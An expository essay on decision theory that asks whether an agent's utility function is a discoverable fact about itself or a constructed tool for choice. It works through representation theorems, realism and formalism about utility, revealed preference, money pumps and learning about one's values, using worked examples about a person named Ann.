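# Whether an agent should treat its utility function as a fact about itself or as a tool for choice

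## What a utility function is, and what it means to call one real

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, such that an agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. It is the central concept of decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices ought to fit together, and economists, psychologists and philosophers all use it to describe what someone wants. An agent can also reason about its own utility function. It may treat the function as a fact about itself, one it could get wrong and might have to learn, or as a tool for keeping its choices in order, one it can rebuild when the tool works badly. The dispute between these attitudes has no settled name, and some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people mean different things when they call a utility function real.

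### Preferences and numbers

Preference is a comparative attitude. An agent that prefers a concert to an evening at home considers the concert more desirable or more choice-worthy, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the word. The agent's preferences rank outcomes, and the description of an outcome has to include everything that matters to the agent. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the methodology of economics, gives the example of a person who may have no preference between coffee and beer as such, but a firm one once the description adds that it is seven in the morning and there is cereal on the table.

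Preferring is also different from choosing. In the same chapter's example, Romeo could elope with Juliet but takes poison because he believes she is dead, not because he prefers death to her. Some economists, following Paul Samuelson, have tried to define preference by choice, but a choice is evidence of a preference only if we also know what the chooser believed.

If an agent can rank every pair of outcomes and its ranking contains no cycles, anyone can represent the ranking with numbers by giving higher-ranked outcomes higher numbers. These numbers show only the order of the outcomes, so they can't guide the agent's choice when it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. Suppose one option gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first option is higher. If we renumber the best outcome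 from 5 to 10, the agent and its ranking stay the same, but the second option's average rises to 5 and is now the higher one.

Early writers did not have this problem because they began with a quantity. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the satisfaction it brings, which he took to grow with the logarithm of a person's wealth, and he assumed the same curve for everyone. Later theorists wanted each person to have her own utility function, covering concerts and walks as well as money, but the philosopher Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* points out that it is not clear that people can find their precise utilities by introspection. The economists known as ordinalists went further and urged everyone to stop treating utility as a numerical magnitude. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*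 explains that this threatened the whole theory, since an agent cannot maximise the average of a quantity that does not exist. Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926 when he recognised that an agent's choices under uncertainty carry more information about its utilities than its ranking of sure things does.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann rediscovered Ramsey's idea and published a simpler version of it in 1944 with Oskar Morgenstern. Economic theory, wrote von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, needed an exact description of the individual's endeavour "to obtain a maximum of utility". Their version works with lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities (a prize may itself be a lottery), and it puts four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among them:

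- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity.** If B comes between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good, to the agent, as B for certain.
- **Independence.** If the agent likes B at least as much as A, it also likes a given chance of B, with C otherwise, at least as much as the same chance of A, with C otherwise.

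Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expectation ranks lotteries exactly as the agent does. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This result is a representation theorem, which shows that a certain kind of function can describe preferences that meet certain conditions. The proof has no bearing on whether anything inside the agent corresponds to the function.

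Suppose Ann prefers a concert to a walk, and a walk to staying home. We assign the concert a utility of 1 and staying home a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between a certain walk and a lottery that gives her the concert with probability *p* and an evening at home otherwise. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and the walk when *p* is close to 0, so by continuity she is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 60%, the walk's utility must equal the lottery's expected utility, which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

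The utilities 1 and 0 were arbitrary choices. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 5, the concert has a utility of 15, staying home 5 and the walk 11. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11, so Ann is still indifferent between the lottery and the walk, and her preferences among all other lotteries are unchanged too. The functions *u* and 10*u* + 5 therefore describe the same agent. The theorem fixes a utility function only up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of any constant, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same temperature. The zero point and the unit are conventions, and Buchak does not count the zero point among the "real" facts about an agent's utilities.

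On both scales, the walk lies six tenths of the way from staying home to the concert. That proportion is a fact about Ann, or at least about her preferences. It would be a mistake to say that the concert is three times as good for her as staying home, which looks true at 15 against 5 but makes no sense at 1 against 0. Some ways of rescaling also change which preferences the numbers represent. Squaring the original numbers keeps the three outcomes in order but lowers the walk to 0.36, and an agent with those utilities would turn down the walk for a lottery that Ann thinks no better than the walk. So if a utility function is a fact about its owner, the fact consists of ratios between intervals. It doesn't include absolute amounts or provide a way to compare Ann with anyone else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, two people can share every preference over lotteries even though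 one finds the best outcome wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad.

Expected utility also changes when beliefs change. Suppose Ann must choose between setting out for the concert and taking her walk. If she sets out and the singer fails to appear, she will spend the evening at home. While she thinks the singer is 80% likely to appear, setting out is worth 0.8, and she goes. If a friend tells her that the singer has a cold and her confidence falls to 40%, setting out is then worth only 0.4, and she takes the walk instead. Her choice has changed even though her utility function is the same. Anyone who claims that an agent has revised its values needs to rule out a change in its beliefs first.

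### Two questions about the number 0.6

Buchak separates two disagreements about what the 0.6 describes. The first is about whether an agent's preferences define its utility function or only provide a way of discovering it. She calls the view that preferences define it constructivism. The second is about whether utility corresponds to something real in the agent's mind, such as strength of desire. Psychological realists hold that it does, and formalists hold that utility is only a convenient way to represent preferences. Her terms are useful because writers have used "realism" both for the view that utility is independent of preferences and for the view that it is psychologically real, and a functionalist accepts only the second.

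| | Utility corresponds to something in the mind | Utility is only a way to represent preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferences are a means of discovering utility** | Non-constructivist realism | (no view) |
| **Preferences define utility** | Functionalism | Formalism |

For a non-constructivist realist, Ann's answers about lotteries measure her desire as a thermometer measures temperature. She wants the walk to a certain degree whether or not anyone asks, and her answers could be wrong about it. Bernoulli's satisfaction was a quantity of this sort. Functionalists agree that the degree of desire is real, but they hold that its role in producing preferences is at least part of what makes it the desire it is, so it could not be wholly independent of them. Formalists regard the 0.6 as shorthand for Ann's indifference between a walk and a particular lottery. No view combines formalism with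 non-constructivism, because anything that preferences merely help us discover has to be something other than the preferences, and Buchak takes non-constructivists to be looking for it in the mind.

*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* holds that utility merely indicates where an alternative stands in a preference ranking, and that it is a confusion to say someone chose a banana because it had more utility. The chapter also holds that preferences are mental states which, together with beliefs, cause choices, and that preferences are open to rational criticism. A formalist about utility can therefore deny that people have utilities in their heads while accepting that they have preferences and beliefs there.

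### Two readings of "maximise expected utility"

Decision theorists commonly advise agents to maximise expected utility, which Buchak says can be read in two ways. On the narrow-scope reading, an agent should maximise the expectation of the utility function she has. On the wide-scope reading, there should be some utility function whose expectation she maximises. By the representation theorem, the wide-scope norm is equivalent to obeying the axioms.

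People who break the axioms illustrate the difference. In one version of a case described by the economist Maurice Allais, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1, because it removes any risk of winning nothing, and prefer Lottery 3 to Lottery 4, where that risk is large either way. Let *u* be the utility of each sum. Once the shared last column cancels in each comparison, the preference for Lottery 2 means that 0.34*u*($2,400) is greater than 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0). The preference for Lottery 3 means that the first quantity is smaller than the second, so no utility function can satisfy both inequalities.

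Someone with these preferences plainly fails the wide-scope norm, and she fails it because no utility function fits her. To fail the narrow-scope norm she would need to have a utility function already and to fall short of it. That is why only the narrow-scope norm needs a function that the agent can fail to maximise. (A defender of the theory can reply that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing, since it comes with regret, and the contradiction then goes away. But if theorists may redescribe outcomes without limit, nobody can ever violate the norm, and it becomes empty.)

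Non-constructivist realists can easily accept that an agent may fail to maximise its utility function, since they think its desires exist whatever its preferences are. For formalists, only the wide-scope norm makes sense. Functionalists have more difficulty explaining such a failure, but Buchak offers them a method. A man who gets up at seven most days to go running, but sometimes sleeps through his alarm, still prefers to exercise in the morning. An interpreter can take the coherent set of preferences closest to his actual ones, derive his desires from that set, and treat the occasional lapse as a failure to act on them. Buchak admits that the method has limits. Some agents' preferences are not close to any coherent set, and an agent whose desires really do conflict will seem more coherent than he is.

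Her example of the car radio shows why the scope of the norm matters. A buyer will pay $200 more for a car with a radio, but she would not pay $200 to have a radio put into a car without one. Assume that the nearest coherent version of the buyer prefers the $200 to the radio. Under the narrow-scope norm, she should stop being willing to pay extra for the car with a radio. Under the wide-scope norm, she may do that, or she may stay willing to pay extra and come to want the radio more, which would change her utility function.

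One worry for a non-constructivist realist is that an agent could satisfy the wide-scope norm by maximising the expectation of a utility function that isn't her own. Ann might satisfy every axiom by choosing, out of habit, as though the walk were worth 0.6 when the strength of her desire puts it at 0.3. Much of the disagreement between realists and constructivists is over whether it makes sense to say that the utility function her choices fit isn't hers. Buchak reports that decision theory began with the narrow-scope norm and a realist view of utility, and that wide-scope, constructivist views are now the most popular.

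### Existence, fixity and authority

Calling a utility function real can mean any of three claims, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

*Existence* is the claim that the function exists independently of the agent's choices. Non-constructivist realists accept it in full. Functionalists accept a weaker version, in which Ann's utilities exist independently of any particular choice but depend on the whole pattern of her preferences. Formalists reject it.

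*Fixity* is the claim that the function does not change. A function can be real without being fixed, since Ann's love of concerts may be real and still be gone by the time she is forty. A formalist could also use one function to describe a man of unbending habits for sixty years without supposing that it referred to anything real. Economists generally treat preferences as stable and as given before the choice, but *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains this as a way of making the theory usable, and adds that changing one's preferences is not irrational. The convention is therefore no evidence that agents keep their values, let alone that an agent able to rewrite itself would choose to keep them (the property called reflective stability).

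*Authority* is the claim that the agent ought to choose according to its utility function because the function is its own. A smoker may have a craving all his life and still deny that it should affect what he does. Similarly, Buchak allows that the car buyer's one stray preference might in principle matter more than the desires it conflicts with. This grants that the buyer has those desires but leaves open whether she should act on them.

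Many ordinary uses of decision theory do not depend on whether a utility function has authority over the agent's choices. Thoma's *Decision Theory*, another handbook chapter, distinguishes using the theory to guide one's own action from using it to judge whether someone acted rationally or to make sense of what they did. A biographer might work out Ann's utility function exactly and use it to explain how she spent her evenings for forty years, without giving Ann any reason to consult it. A sound standard for judging actions can also be a poor guide to acting. Thoma notes that this would be true if most people were bad at working out their expected utilities and did better with simpler rules.

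José Luis Bermúdez objects to the idea of securing authority by counting only an agent's considered preferences, the ones on which its choices and its words agree. Buchak (2009) sets out his objection in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of his book of that name. When an agent's choices and words disagree, it has to decide which of the two to endorse. To decide that, it needs considered preferences about which to endorse, and the same problem arises for those. This regress counts against any proposal on which an agent settles what has authority over it by consulting preferences whose authority is still in doubt.

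Moral realism is separate from the claims of existence, fixity and authority. It holds that there are facts about what is good, whereas those claims concern what a given agent values. A cruel man's utility function could exist in his mind, never change, and have full authority over what it is rational for him to do, and a moral realist would still say that what he values is bad. Conversely, someone who thinks that nothing is good or bad in itself can believe that there is a fact about how much Ann wants to go for a walk. Rationality, in the decision theorist's sense, is a norm but not a moral one, and many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that a desire cannot by itself be contrary to reason.

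People confuse the two topics because some theorists use "utility" to mean the goodness of outcomes. Buchak describes this reading in her review, along with Bermúdez's objection that it cannot guide action, since an agent has access to what is good only through its own beliefs about it. Utility in this sense is not defined by anyone's preferences and does not exist in anyone's mind, so Ann would learn nothing about herself from a theory of it.

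### The discovery view and the tool view

On the **discovery view**, an agent should treat its utility function as a fact about itself that it can learn and be wrong about. On the **tool view**, it should treat its utility function as a summary or device for making choices, with no standing apart from that use.

The discovery view and the tool view are both about how an agent should treat the function, so neither can be inferred directly from Buchak's grid. The discovery view requires the function to exist in some form and to have some authority, because an agent would have little point in correcting its picture of a function that had no bearing on what it should do. The function need not be fixed, since people can learn about things that change, such as the weather. On the tool view, the function has no authority of its own. Formalists reach that conclusion most directly, but a psychological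 realist could reach it too, if she thought that desires have real strengths and that the function an agent deliberates with need not copy them.

Both sides can accept that Ann may be wrong about her preferences. She may say that she is indifferent at 60% and find, when offered a real lottery, that the figure is 70%. A formalist can say that she had misjudged her own preferences. The two sides disagree when her preferences are coherent and she knows what they are. On the discovery view, at least as a non-constructivist realist would hold it, she can still ask whether the function that fits them is truly hers, whereas on the tool view the only question left is whether it serves her choices well.

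## The case for treating the utility function as a tool

The main argument for the tool view begins with the representation theorem and runs as follows:

1. The theorem starts from an agent's preferences and derives a utility function from them.
2. The function adds no information to the preferences. Given a zero and a unit, anyone with a full list of Ann's preferences among lotteries could work out her function, and anyone with the function could write out the list.
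3. Other functions, combined with other decision rules, fit the same preferences just as well.
4. So nothing in Ann's preferences makes one of these functions her own.

A formalist then adds that nothing besides Ann's preferences could single out one function as hers. If her preferences don't either, she can't be mistaken about which function is hers, and she may as well use whichever is most convenient. Few decision theorists would dispute that the theorem starts from preferences or that the function summarises them. They disagree about how different the rival functions are, and about whether something besides her preferences could single one out.

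### Two functions that fit Ann

Ann's original function *u* assigns 1 to the concert, 0.6 to the walk and 0 to staying home. Its square, *v*, lowers the walk to 0.36. An agent who averages *v* in the ordinary way chooses differently from Ann, but suppose the agent takes the square root of each outcome's *v* before averaging.

| Option | Average of *u* | Average of *v* | Average of √*v* |
|---|---|---|---|
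| A certain walk | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Concert 50%, home 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Concert 40%, walk 40%, home 20% | 0.64 | 0.544 | 0.64 |

Averaging *v* ranks the even gamble above the certain walk, but averaging √*v* ranks it below. Because √*v* equals *u* for every outcome, averaging √*v* agrees with averaging *u* about every possible lottery. The same method works with cubes, logarithms or any other transformation that keeps the outcomes in order, provided that the decision rule reverses the transformation before averaging. The theorem therefore fixes Ann's function up to a zero and a unit only if we assume that she averages utilities in the ordinary way. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, concede something close to this even though they think that preferences are real mental states. They write that if certain structural constraints are set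 aside, any order-preserving transformation of a utility function may arguably represent the agent too.

The two functions fit different stories about Ann. In one, she wants the walk six tenths as much as the concert, measured from an evening at home, and she weighs outcomes by their probabilities. In the other, she wants the walk only about a third as much, but she is cautious, so she prefers a sure walk to a gamble that her desires alone would favour. We could not learn which story is true by offering her lotteries.

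### Rival functions or rival notations

A sceptic will say that *v* with square roots is just *u* written differently. To assess this objection, we need a test for when two representations differ only in notation. Most of the relevant work is about beliefs.

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raised the parallel problem for credences, or degrees of belief, which decision theorists usually measure by probabilities between 0 and 1. If we multiply each probability by 9 and add 1, certainty gets 10 and impossibility gets 1. Ann's 80% confidence that the singer will appear becomes 8.2 and her 20% confidence that he won't becomes 2.8, which add up to 11, more than certainty. These numbers break the laws of probability, but we can compensate by changing how we score each option. We multiply each outcome's utility by the new number, subtract the utility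 once, and add up the results. Setting out for the concert then scores 8.2 × 1 − 1 = 7.2, since the evening at home adds nothing, and the certain walk scores 10 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 5.4. Every score is nine times the ordinary expected utility, so the ranking never changes. Unless we simply assume the ordinary rule, Ann's preferences are compatible both with credences that obey the laws of probability and with credences that don't.

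Zynda responded with what he called weak realism, the view that the only real features of someone's credences are those that all the fitting functions share. He thought these features were just the ordering of events by how confident the person is in each. He combined this with Patrick Maher's view that attributions of probability and utility are "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences", which is very nearly the tool view.

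Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, thinks that Zynda gave up too much, and uses length to explain why. On the metre scale, a rod made from a 1-metre piece and a 2-metre piece measures 3, because we add. Someone could instead record 10 raised to the power of the length in metres. The pieces would then measure 10 and 100, and the rod 1,000, because on this scale we multiply. Addition on the metre scale still corresponds to something in the rods, even though the second scale uses multiplication instead. A number's meaning depends on the scale, and anyone who changes the scale has to rewrite the laws that use the number.

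Elliott turns this into a test. For him, a decision theory is a rule that links preferences to credences and utilities, along with limits on which credences and utilities the rule accepts. In the simplest cases, two theories express the same thing if one fixed conversion turns the first theory's credences into the second's, another does the same for utilities, and the converted pair always yields the same preferences as the original pair. Zynda's numbers pass this test, so they are ordinary credences in an unfamiliar format.

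Elliott works through his conversions for credences, but his definition also covers utilities. By that definition, *u* with ordinary averages and *v* with square roots are one description of Ann in two notations, because squaring converts every non-negative *u* into its *v* without changing her preferences. The sceptic is therefore right about this pair, but a realist can accept that both functions fit and say that Ann has one strength of desire, which can be written in two ways. The functions are real rivals only if the square root stands for something in Ann, such as a caution that could have been greater or smaller while her desires stayed the same. Elliott takes a similar view of theories that add a separate attitude to risk: as usually interpreted, they describe a different psychology even when the preferences match.

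He also discusses a case that helps the tool theorist more, because it keeps the ordinary rule of multiplying values by probabilities and adding the results. Suppose Ann's evening depends on whether the mayor wins re-election, which she thinks is as likely as not. Whoever wins, she values a concert at 1, a walk at 0.6 and an evening at home at 0. A second Ann gives the mayor only one chance in four. She values every outcome at twice the first Ann's figure if the mayor wins, and at two thirds of it if the mayor loses. A concert if the mayor wins, and an evening at home otherwise, is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the first Ann and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the second. A walk whatever happens is worth 0.6 to the first Ann and 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.6 to the second. They agree about every option of this kind, yet they differ in both their beliefs and their values. No fixed conversion can turn one Ann's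 values into the other's, because the first Ann's 0.6 for a walk would have to become both 1.2 and 0.4. Elliott concludes that the two descriptions mean different things, whereas a constructivist has to say that they mean the same.

This supports the premise about rival functions, and a realist can't dismiss the difference between those functions as notation. But it also exposes the gap in the argument, because if the two Anns differ, then preferences leave out some facts about what people value, and a realist will want to look for those facts elsewhere. Elliott, who is such a realist, holds that utilities are psychological quantities that exist independently of preferences and help to cause them.

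### Revealed preference and "as-if" models

One way to close the gap is to deny that choice theory has anything to describe beyond choices. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer did this in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), a defence of revealed preference theory. They treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms, and by their definition someone prefers *x* to *y* if and only if she would choose *x* over *y* given the opportunity. They also hold that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. If so, the difference between the two Anns is only one of wording. Moscati (2021) reviews the debate that followed their paper in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*.

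Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a claim about evidence with a claim about what exists. An economist may decide to use only people's choices as evidence, but it doesn't follow that they are evidence of nothing beyond the choices themselves. Archaeologists, for example, study broken pots to learn about the people who used them. The argument for the tool view depends on the claim about what exists, and a rule about evidence doesn't establish that claim.

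Equating preference with choice also causes problems within economics, and Moscati lists several. Game theorists rely on players' preferences between situations that no player can choose, because those situations also depend on what the others do. People also choose carelessly or from inexperience, and then their choices misrepresent their preferences. Johanna Thoma has defended a milder version, in which economists equate preference with choice to avoid commitments about psychological processes they know little about. Moscati agrees about the benefits but says that she leaves out the drawbacks. In any case, Thoma's argument applies to economists studying Ann, not to Ann herself, who has access to her own mind.

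A less drastic position goes back to Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who argued in 1948 that people choose *as if* they calculated expected utilities, and that the theory does not depend on whether they really do. Moscati sees the dispute over preferences as one instance of the dispute between realists and antirealists about unobservable things in science. He reads decision models, including the newer ones that psychologists prefer, as "as-if" models because he thinks the mental operations they describe are too demanding for real people to carry out. He still talks about preferences and utilities, and he doesn't reduce them to behaviour, but he doesn't assume that the words refer to anything in the mind.

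The as-if reading suits an onlooker who wants to predict or explain Ann's choices. Ann has a different reason for not caring which function is hers. The rival functions always recommend the same option, so even if only one of them matched her desires, finding out which would never change what she did. She can accept this reason and still believe that her desires have definite strengths, but it assumes that she already has a preference about every option.

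### Deciding when preferences run out

People often neither prefer one option to another nor are indifferent between them. Suppose Ann has two job offers. One pays $60,000 and leaves her two evenings a week free, while the other pays $52,000 and leaves her four. She doesn't prefer either job. If she were indifferent, adding $500 to one salary would make her prefer that job, but it doesn't. Her preferences violate completeness, so no utility function represents them.

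She can build a utility function anyway. If she values each free weekly evening at $3,000 a year, the offers are worth $66,000 and $64,000 to her, and she takes the better-paid job. At $5,000 an evening, they are worth $70,000 and $72,000, and she takes the other. The offers are equal at $4,000, and her existing preferences don't settle whether an evening is worth more or less than that. So she chooses a value, perhaps after trying it out on easier comparisons, and uses it to decide. Next year, when she has a job and no offers to compare, she can forget about it.

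She could also just pick one, but a series of picks can go wrong. Suppose she holds the $60,000 offer and swaps it for the $52,000 one, since she has no preference against doing so. She then swaps that for a job exactly like the first except that it pays $59,500. Neither swap went against her preferences, yet she now has a job that she ranks below the one she started with. With a fixed price this can't happen, because at $3,000 an evening she refuses the first swap, and at $5,000 she refuses the second. (A good memory would also protect her, if she made a rule of never accepting a job worse than one she had already given up. The function is one safeguard among several.)

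Using a theory to guide choices may call for a different interpretation from using it to explain them. Dietrich and List, who defend their realism only for explanatory economics, mention that Samir Okasha favours a behaviourist reading when the theory is used to prescribe. Ann's price for an evening fits that suggestion fairly well, since she did not need to believe that the price was already in her mind before she set it. A defender of the discovery view can reply that she didn't know how much she cares about her evenings, and the price was her guess. The example doesn't settle who is right, but it does show that an agent can use a utility function competently without believing that it describes her.

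### Can a summary explain a choice?

If an economist works out Ann's utility function from her preferences, he can't then explain those preferences by citing the function. That would be like explaining a man's height by the number on the tape measure. Critics of the tool view see this as a serious weakness, because people do seem to explain one another's choices rather well by citing what the chooser wants.

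Dietrich and List compare preferences and beliefs to the Higgs boson, which physicists accepted before anyone had detected it because their best theory could not be true without it. Our best theories of decision-making contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. If economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally accept that these correspond to something real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. Dietrich and List also use Amartya Sen's example of choices that need a mental explanation. A dinner guest who likes large apples takes the medium one when offered a large, a medium and a small, but takes the small one when only the medium and the small are left. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices. Politeness easily explains them, but so would a hunger for approval, or an elaborate taste for particular apples in particular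 company. All three explanations fit what he picks here, but each would lead us to expect a different answer if we asked him why, and perhaps different behavior at other dinners.

Moscati objects that this makes the theorist's concepts real "by fiat". It also assumes that there is one best theory and that it includes preferences, whereas some respectable models of choice contain only simple rules of thumb. The charge of fiat is a little harsh, since Dietrich and List ask us to accept only well-supported theories, and only provisionally. The point about rival theories is harder to answer. Dietrich and List also identify mental states by the roles they play. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, argues that hypotheses about such states reduce to hypotheses about dispositions to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. If he is right, the mentalist's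 explanation of the guest's behaviour is closer to the behaviourist's than either would like.

A tool theorist doesn't have to win this argument, though, since even a formalist about utility can accept that preferences are real. The guest's politeness explains his choice, and attaching a number to the medium apple would add nothing to that explanation. But if Ann takes the better-paid job after working out that it comes to $66,000, her utility function helps explain her choice because she consulted it, just as a shopping list helps explain what is in someone's basket. This is true whether or not the function described her before she wrote it down.

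The objection therefore weakens revealed preference theory much more than the tool view. The tool theorist still needs an account of preferences, including why an agent's preferences are coherent enough for a single function to summarise them. A realist can readily answer that stable desires produce them.

### A new function for every choice

Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* (2008), raises a problem about choices made over time. Suppose that Ann chooses a concert over a walk on Monday, a walk over a film on Tuesday, and a film over a concert on Wednesday. No single utility function fits these choices, because the concert would need a higher number than the walk, the walk a higher number than the film, and the film a higher number than the concert. But if we give Ann a new function each day, every choice maximises utility by the function in force when she makes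 it. We can do the same for any sequence of choices, so if an agent may change functions at will, no sequence can violate the advice to maximise expected utility.

A realist can answer in principle, because on her view there is a fact about whether Ann's desires changed on Wednesday or she acted against them. The tool theorist has to answer by considering what the function is for. If Ann replaces her function after every choice, it can't guide the next one, and it summarises nothing because each choice needs its own function. *u* is useful partly because one number, 0.6 for the walk, covers her answers to many questions about concerts, walks and evenings at home. So the tool theorist can require a function to last a reasonable time and cover many choices. She can also ask for signs of a change other than the choice in question. If Ann has come to rank films above concerts, she should be willing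 to give up more for a film ticket than she was on Monday, and still be willing on Thursday.

These requirements give the theory content again, but the reasonable period to cover depends on the use. A shop that stocks tickets may want a summary of Ann's tastes over a year, while a friend planning the weekend needs only this week's. The shop would treat Wednesday's choice as a lapse, while the friend may see it as the start of a new taste. A tool theorist can accept that neither is wrong. But the theorist can't tell Ann on Wednesday evening that she is making a mistake by her own values, unless some utility function already sets the standard for her choices.

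### Strong inclinations and the money pump

Suppose Ann has set her price at $3,000 an evening, and her utility function ranks the $60,000 job higher. When she is about to sign, she feels strongly drawn to the other job. On the discovery view, she may have a reason to resist, since the function may record what she really wants and the feeling may be a passing mood. If the function is only a device she made up last week, it is hard to see why it should outrank how she feels now.

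The usual reply is that incoherent agents lose money. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an early version of this argument in 1955. Suppose Ann has all three cyclical preferences at the same time, preferring the concert to the walk, the walk to the film and the film to the concert, and will pay a trader a dollar to swap any ticket for one she prefers. She starts with the walk and pays a dollar for the concert. She pays another dollar to exchange the concert for the film, and a third to exchange the film for the walk. She now has the ticket she started with and three dollars less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. An agent who maximises the expectation of a single utility function is safe from this trader, because her utility can't rise with every swap and end where it started.

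This is a respectable but inconclusive argument for having *some* utility function. Ann might foresee the whole series of trades and refuse the first, or she might never meet such a trader.

The money-pump argument gives her no reason to obey the function she has. If she follows her inclination and takes the $52,000 job, she has made only one choice, and nobody can pump her without a cycle. If she worries about consistency, she can raise her price to $5,000 an evening, and her choice then fits a function. Even where a cycle exists, the argument shows only that she shouldn't hold all three preferences together. It doesn't show which one to drop, so it gives her no reason to drop the one she feels most strongly. In Buchak's terms, a money pump supports the wide-scope norm, on which some function should fit, but not the narrow-scope norm.

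A tool theorist can still defend last week's price. A budget is useless to someone who ignores it whenever she sees something she wants. Ann set a price because she expected her feelings about the two jobs to swing from day to day, which is also a reason not to drop it at the first strong feeling. But this defence depends on the price being about right. If the pull towards the lower-paid job lasts for a month, she will probably conclude that $3,000 was too low, and the tool theorist will agree that the function was a bad tool for her. That judgment needs a standard other than the old function, which ranked the other job higher, or the new one, which she hasn't yet adopted. If the standard is how much she cares about her evenings, she has been treating that as something she could get wrong.

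## The case for treating it as a fact one can be wrong about

Writers on rationality often say that "the utility function is not up for grabs." Ann can use decision theory to work out how to get concerts and free evenings, but not to find out whether she ought to want them. If she loved evenings at home instead of concerts, she would get what she wanted far more often, because evenings at home are cheap and always available. But since she loves concerts now, that gives her no reason to change.

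The saying allows an exception. What Ann thinks she wants may differ from what she does want, and then she should correct her opinion. On this way of thinking, her utility function is rather like her blood group: she can't pick it to suit her convenience, but she can be mistaken about it. This suggests an argument from error:

1. People sometimes have false beliefs about what they value.
2. A belief is false only if something makes it false.
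3. So there is a fact about what a person values that does not depend on what she believes about it.

Step 2 seems correct. Most of the dispute is over step 1, because many apparent mistakes about values may be changes of mind or mistakes about something else. A formalist can also accept the conclusion if "what a person values" means only her preferences. The argument doesn't settle what else the fact might consist in.

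### Learning and learning about

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) defend step 1 by looking at how people talk. One person says she thought she wanted something, but tried it and found it disappointing. Another says he pursued an aim for years and now thinks it was a social script. A third is embarrassed by what she took, as a teenager, to be the highest goal in life. Each says that a belief about a value was wrong, not merely that one urge has replaced another.

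Wentworth and Lorell use these remarks to separate learning from learning *about*. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it more often, but its behaviour can adapt to its surroundings in this way without the rat having a representation of them. An astronomer who revises her estimate of a planet's orbit is learning about the planet, because she changes her representation of it to fit the evidence. Wentworth and Lorell think that people learn about their values as the astronomer does, by updating a best guess at what they value.

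The three remarks are not equally good evidence for this. Suppose Ann has always said she wants to play the cello, but she takes lessons and is bored. She may have learned only that practice is more repetitive than she imagined. Her utility function could have given a low number to two hours of scales all along, in which case she was wrong about the cello and not about her utility function. The embarrassed adult may simply have different values from the ones she had at fifteen. People also say "I used to love that, and I don't any more", which describes a change rather than a mistake.

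The social script is a better case. A man who has spent ten years in a career knows what it is like, so he can't blame a false belief about the job. He also denies that he stopped wanting it, because he says he never wanted it. He could be rewriting his past, as people often do after leaving a job.

Even if everyone who talks this way is sincere, the talk is evidence about how people think of themselves. Wentworth and Lorell infer from it that something in our heads works like beliefs about values. But a belief can be about something that doesn't exist. A footnote to their essay gives the example of a confused reasoner who might have beliefs about the present location of a nonexistent dog. To show that the values themselves exist, Wentworth and Lorell need to explain where the evidence for beliefs about them comes from.

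### Felt reward as evidence

An agent could pursue almost any values in the same world, so observing how things are doesn't seem to tell it how things should be. This gap between "is" and "ought" makes it unclear what could count as evidence about its values. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the evidence is felt reward, meaning the bodily signals of enjoyment and disgust that seem to drive much of our liking and disliking. They treat the reward as evidence of the value, not as the value itself. A pleasant taste is evidence that one values the food, just as a cough is evidence of a cold.

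Their example is a man who eats escamoles for the first time without knowing what they are. He enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone tells him that they are ant larvae. He pictures himself chewing squirming insects, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Another person tells him that escamoles are very healthy. He already believes that he values health, so he raises his estimate by an amount that depends on how much he trusts that person. He need not feel anything this time, because an ordinary belief about nutrition is enough to change his belief about a value.

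Later he thinks about the disgust. It could have come from his values, or from an automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth. He knows he has the aversion, and it would have produced the disgust whatever he valued. The disgust is therefore weaker evidence about his values than he first thought, so he reverses part of the earlier downgrade. He may still feel queasy at the next plateful, but he partly overrides the feeling.

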